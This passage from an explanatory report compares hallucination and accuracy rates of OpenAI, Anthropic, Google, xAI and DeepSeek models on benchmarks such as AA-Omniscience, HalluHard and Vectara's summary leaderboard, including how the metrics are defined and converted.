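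Two further tests, which published no result for o3, show how much GPT-5 still gets wrong on hard material. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which the researchers call its hallucination rate. That is about 49% of all questions. GPT-5 itself wrote and filtered the questions, which may have biased the results.

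*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. GPT-5 thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%, compared with 71.8% for the version without thinking, which did worse in all four subjects. Web search lowered the rate of a later GPT-5 model from 53.8% to 38.2%.

### The October update

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports slightly worse SimpleQA results for a newer version of GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT. Between the 15 August and 3 October versions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

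The model mainly replaced right answers with wrong ones, rather than guessing at questions it had previously declined to answer. It had declined only about 5% of questions in August, which left little room for more guessing, and it declined about 4% in October. Its error rate among attempted questions rose from about 52% to 54%. The changes are also small. Chance alone could account for about 2 points, and o4-mini's figures had differed by 4 points between OpenAI documents.

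OpenAI made the update to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and it reported large gains in that area. The drop in factual accuracy, if it is real, may be a side effect. In the addendum, OpenAI does not comment on the drop.

The addendum doesn't cover GPT-5 thinking, the model behind the 80% claim. That claim doesn't apply to the fast model, which often answers people who type a question into ChatGPT. For the fast model, OpenAI claimed a smaller improvement, over GPT-4o instead of o3. Without search, the fast model answered about half of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, a similar share to o3.

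### What OpenAI disclosed about the method

OpenAI said little in its launch posts about how it reduced hallucinations. It wrote that it had "particularly invested" in reliability on complex, open-ended questions and had added new tests of long answers. In the developer post, it said it had trained GPT-5 "to be more self-aware of its own limitations" and advised users to verify the model's work when the stakes are high. Neither post describes the reward or the training data, or compares versions of the model trained with and without a particular change.

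In September, OpenAI recommended that tests penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. It did not say whether it had applied the same principle in training GPT-5. The second-hand summary of Max Schwarzer's interview suggests that it had. The small model's results also resemble those of the *TruthRL* experiments, in which models learned to abstain once wrong answers scored lower than abstentions, but a different training method could have produced similar results.

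A uniform penalty would also not explain the gap between the model sizes. When GPT-5 did not get a SimpleQA Verified question right, it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5 mini gave a wrong answer in only 28% of such cases. One possible reason, given in OpenAI's September post, is that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how far to trust itself.

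But by that reasoning o4-mini should also have been cautious, yet it answered almost every question on SimpleQA. OpenAI must have changed something else between the two small models that had much less effect on the large one.

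## Results for later models in 2025 and 2026

The tests changed after GPT-5, so it is hard to tell whether later models reversed the rise. OpenAI checked GPT-5.2 for hallucinations on ordinary ChatGPT prompts instead of SimpleQA or PersonQA, and Vectara replaced the articles in its test with a larger and harder set. The most useful record of factual recall since late 2025 is AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist questions on which GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%.

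On that test, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. DeepSeek's models still answered nearly every question, at least until July 2026. There is much less evidence on summaries, and it does not show whether DeepSeek corrected R1's tendency to add details.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, define the hallucination rate as

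wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model that always answers and never gives a partly correct answer scores 100% no matter how much it knows.

OpenAI's April 2025 figures are very different under this definition. On PersonQA, o1 answered 16% of the questions wrongly and did not answer 37%, so its converted rate is 16 / (16 + 37), or 30%.

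| Model | PersonQA, OpenAI's rate | PersonQA, converted | SimpleQA, OpenAI's rate | SimpleQA, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 30% | 44% | 83% |
| o3 | 33% | 80% | 51% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 75% | 79% | 99% |

The conversion makes o3's rise on PersonQA look steeper because it counts only the questions a model did not get right, and o1 mostly abstained on those. It also makes o4-mini look slightly better than o3, although o4-mini gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If OpenAI's PersonQA rates are shares of attempted questions rather than all questions, the converted figures are about 17% for o1 and 71% for o3, so the rise is steep either way.

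GPT-5's 81% on AA-Omniscience therefore does not mean that four in five of its answers were wrong. Some of its answers were also marked wrong only because they were imprecise. The grading rules reject "1.5" as a software version number when the reference answer is "1.5.0".

Jackson and colleagues rank models by a separate index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule of Wei and colleagues with a penalty of 1. A program that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

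The index and the hallucination rate together reveal a model's accuracy even where nobody has printed it. If *n* is the index and *r* the rate, both written as fractions, then

accuracy = (*n* + *r*) / (1 + *r*).

DeepSeek V4 Flash has an index of −23 and a hallucination rate of 96%. The formula gives an accuracy of 37% for these values, which matches the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported.

### Recall without search

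The table shows results, in percent, on the original version of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis published two of the figures used for each row, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
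| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 43 | 53 | 3 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 37 | 60 | 3 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 37 | 53 | 10 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |

With 6,000 questions, chance accounts for less than 2 points of any difference between two models. Rounding can shift the calculated shares by about another point, and Fable 5.1's rate by somewhat more.

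The table omits GPT-6 Astra because its accuracy is known only as a range. Astra led Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 ranking with an index of 44, compared with about −10 for GPT-5. Its accuracy was at least 44%, since the index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and at most 65%, since Claude models had the three highest accuracies in that ranking, from 65% to 67%. Astra therefore answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, less than half of GPT-5's share, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. It answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 and declined a larger share of those it could not answer correctly.

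OpenAI's later models did not become steadily more cautious. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 57%. But *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that it gave wrong answers more often than its peers and admitted ignorance less often. The article lists GPT-5.5 at 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. If those are points on the AA-Omniscience index, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. That rate is higher than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and GPT-5.5 had fewer of those.

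Anthropic's results show the same effect more strongly. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 31 more right answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.1 and 7 fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate was 73%, up from 49%. The newer model was less cautious on the questions it did not answer correctly, but there were far fewer of those, so the two rates alone would give the false impression that Anthropic's models had become less reliable. Fable 5.1's score also includes a fallback, apparently another model that takes over some requests, so some of the answers may not be its own.

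xAI's change was almost entirely one of caution, as far as the hallucination rates show. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026 two reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rates in the ranking, 17% and 22%. Both are below the 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Jackson and colleagues had singled out for its low rate.

A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger open models tend to contain more knowledge but do not consistently hallucinate less. This is consistent with the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified, where the smaller model declined to answer much more often.

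### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek's newer models answered more accurately but no more cautiously. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, with reasoning on, V4 Pro scored 11 points higher on the index than V3.2, mainly because it was more accurate, but its hallucination rate also rose. V4 Pro and V4 Flash withheld an answer or gave a partly correct one for only about 3% of questions, despite the test's instruction to admit ignorance.

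The July update of V4 Flash is one of the clearest examples of a model declining more questions with no change in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate fell by 11 points to 84%, while its accuracy stayed at 37%. Its size also stayed the same, at 284 billion parameters. It gave about 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, though more than half of its answers were still wrong. Because it gave as many right answers as before, it scores higher than the earlier version under any penalty for wrong answers.

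None of these tests included summarizing a supplied article, the task used to test R1. They neither confirm nor contradict the reduction in hallucinations claimed for R1's May 2025 update. Artificial Analysis compared V4 with V3.2, not with R1 or V3.1.

### New questions in October 2026

Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Results from the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are therefore not comparable with those in the table above, but they show how far apart the leading models were in October 2026. The figures are percentages, and all are calculated except Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's accuracy.

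| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and Fable 5.1 came third with 46. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, though possibly only because it declined to answer less often. It scores higher than Carbon under Wei and colleagues' scoring rule when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54, and Carbon scores higher above that. Fable 5.1 might suit a user who wants a quick lead to check, while Carbon would be better for someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

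Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and answered at most about 4 in 100 questions incorrectly. It was not among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It therefore withheld an answer or gave a partly correct one on at least about half the questions.

The Decoder reported that Google's earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, still hallucinated frequently on the original test despite its high accuracy. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, it declined only about 1% of the questions. The results can't be compared exactly because the test now uses new questions. But the hallucination rate ignores questions the model gets right, so removing easy questions should affect it less than accuracy. That change is therefore unlikely to explain a rate as low as 4%.

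Training on the test questions is an unlikely explanation for these scores. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and models trained on those should score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average index was 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

The results may be biased in Google's favour, because Jackson and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade the answers in 2025. They chose it after finding that it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. Checking a date or a name against a reference answer also leaves little room for bias.

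### Answers with search

After GPT-5, OpenAI's own hallucination tests focused on answers to representative ChatGPT prompts. In the tests of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a language model with web access counted the wrong claims and the responses with at least one major error.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives the share of ChatGPT answers without errors for two models. The table shows the remainder, the percentage of answers that contained an error.

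| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.1 | 12.0 |

GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 mostly when search was on. Search removed about 31% of the faulty answers for GPT-5.1 and 49% for GPT-5.2, while the two models had nearly the same rate of faulty answers without it. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts. If there were 1,000, the difference without search could easily be due to chance, and the difference with search would slightly exceed its 2.3-point margin of error. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.2 at a higher effort setting than GPT-5.1, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.2 as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

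These error rates may not be comparable with the 4.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI published them four months later, and its launch post for GPT-5.2 has no figure for GPT-5 that would show whether the prompts and the grader had stayed the same. The difference between GPT-5's 4.8% and GPT-5.1's 8.8% is therefore not good evidence that errors nearly doubled.

In the system card, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current news. This is probably the share of individual claims that were wrong. If each answer contained seven claims and 0.9% of claims were wrong, about 6% of answers would have at least one error, which is close to the 6.1% in the launch post.

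OpenAI dropped tests of factual errors from the baseline safety evaluations in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which cover disallowed content, health and bias, among other subjects. The health results are still relevant because GPT-5.4 wrote longer answers than GPT-5.2 (an average of 3,311 characters, compared with 2,676) and asked users for much less context before answering. OpenAI listed poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. The overall health score hardly changed (62.6% against 63.3%).

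Error rates are far higher on harder questions, even with search. Each of the 950 questions in the HalluHard benchmark starts a conversation in which another model asks two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30%. Its rate without search was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with search was 38.2%.

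Without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard was 11 points lower than that of GPT-5 thinking. On ChatGPT prompts, the rate fell by only 0.7 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but that comparison covers one update instead of two, and HalluHard's questions are much harder.

Models that decline to answer when unsure have an advantage once search is available, because a system can look up the answers they withhold. Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 for such systems. If a search supplied the right answer to half of the questions in the "withheld or partly right" column and left the rest unanswered, Haiku 4.5 would go from 16 right answers per 100 questions to 47, and GPT-5 from 39 to 45. Haiku would still give 22 wrong answers and GPT-5 49. In practice, many systems search before answering, which reduces this advantage. Jackson and colleagues also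 point out that a model with little knowledge may search badly, for example because it does not recognise an acronym.

### Summaries on Vectara's new articles

Vectara rebuilt its leaderboard nearly two years after launching it. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, the test grew from 1,000 to more than 7,700 articles, including both simple and complex texts and some longer than before. The old articles had made it hard to tell good models apart.

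The hallucination rates in the table come from CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, which reproduces Vectara's results as of May 2026. Because a third party copied them, they are less certain than figures taken directly from Vectara.

| Model | Summaries judged unsupported |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

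Only results on the same articles are comparable, because longer articles need longer summaries, which leave more room for additions. These models' rates therefore don't show that they are worse at summarizing than DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 3.9% in Vectara's first R1 test, or about as bad as R1, which had 14.3%.

If every model summarized all 7,700 articles, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 1 point. In that case, the first three models are too close to rank, and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than each of them. Opus is the largest of Anthropic's three model lines here, and Haiku is the smallest. A model with more stored knowledge has more background detail to add, as R1 did when it called *Weekly Idol* South Korean. That could explain the order, but the rates do not separate true additions from false ones.

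CodingFleet listed DeepSeek V4 Flash among the models that Vectara had not yet tested on the new articles. A score for V4 Flash alone would not be enough to show whether DeepSeek has corrected what Vectara called overhelping. Someone would have to run R1 and a current DeepSeek model on the same articles and have people read what the models added, as Vectara's annotators did with 50 pairs of summaries in 2025.

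### The same model with more and less reasoning

Comparing models from different companies cannot show whether reasoning itself raises the hallucination rate, because the models differ in too many other ways. On the AA-Omniscience index, for example, Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model, did better than the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. But reasoning versions of Grok had the lowest hallucination rates in April 2026.

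Comparisons within GPT-5's family mostly favour reasoning. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5 thinking were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the fast model, which answers without reasoning first. The thinking model also made more correct claims per response (7.2 against 5.9), so it did not lower its error rate by writing less. The two models were trained separately, though, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. On HalluHard, where GPT-5 had no search, the version with thinking also did better, by 7 points.

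Changing the effort setting of a single model is a better test. Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and grouped it with models that have relatively high knowledge but low reliability, so reducing its reasoning did not make it cautious. Zhao and colleagues found similar results for GPT-5, but not for some other models.

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on HalluWorld hardly changed with reasoning effort, but this is weak evidence about its factual recall, where its main weakness was answering questions it should have declined.

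Vectara's early 2025 experiment, in which a step-by-step instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3's hallucination rate, is still the most direct evidence of how reasoning affects hallucination in summaries. The May 2026 scores compare different models, not one model with its reasoning on and off. Several current models let users change the amount of reasoning, so Vectara could run that comparison on its new articles without training a model.
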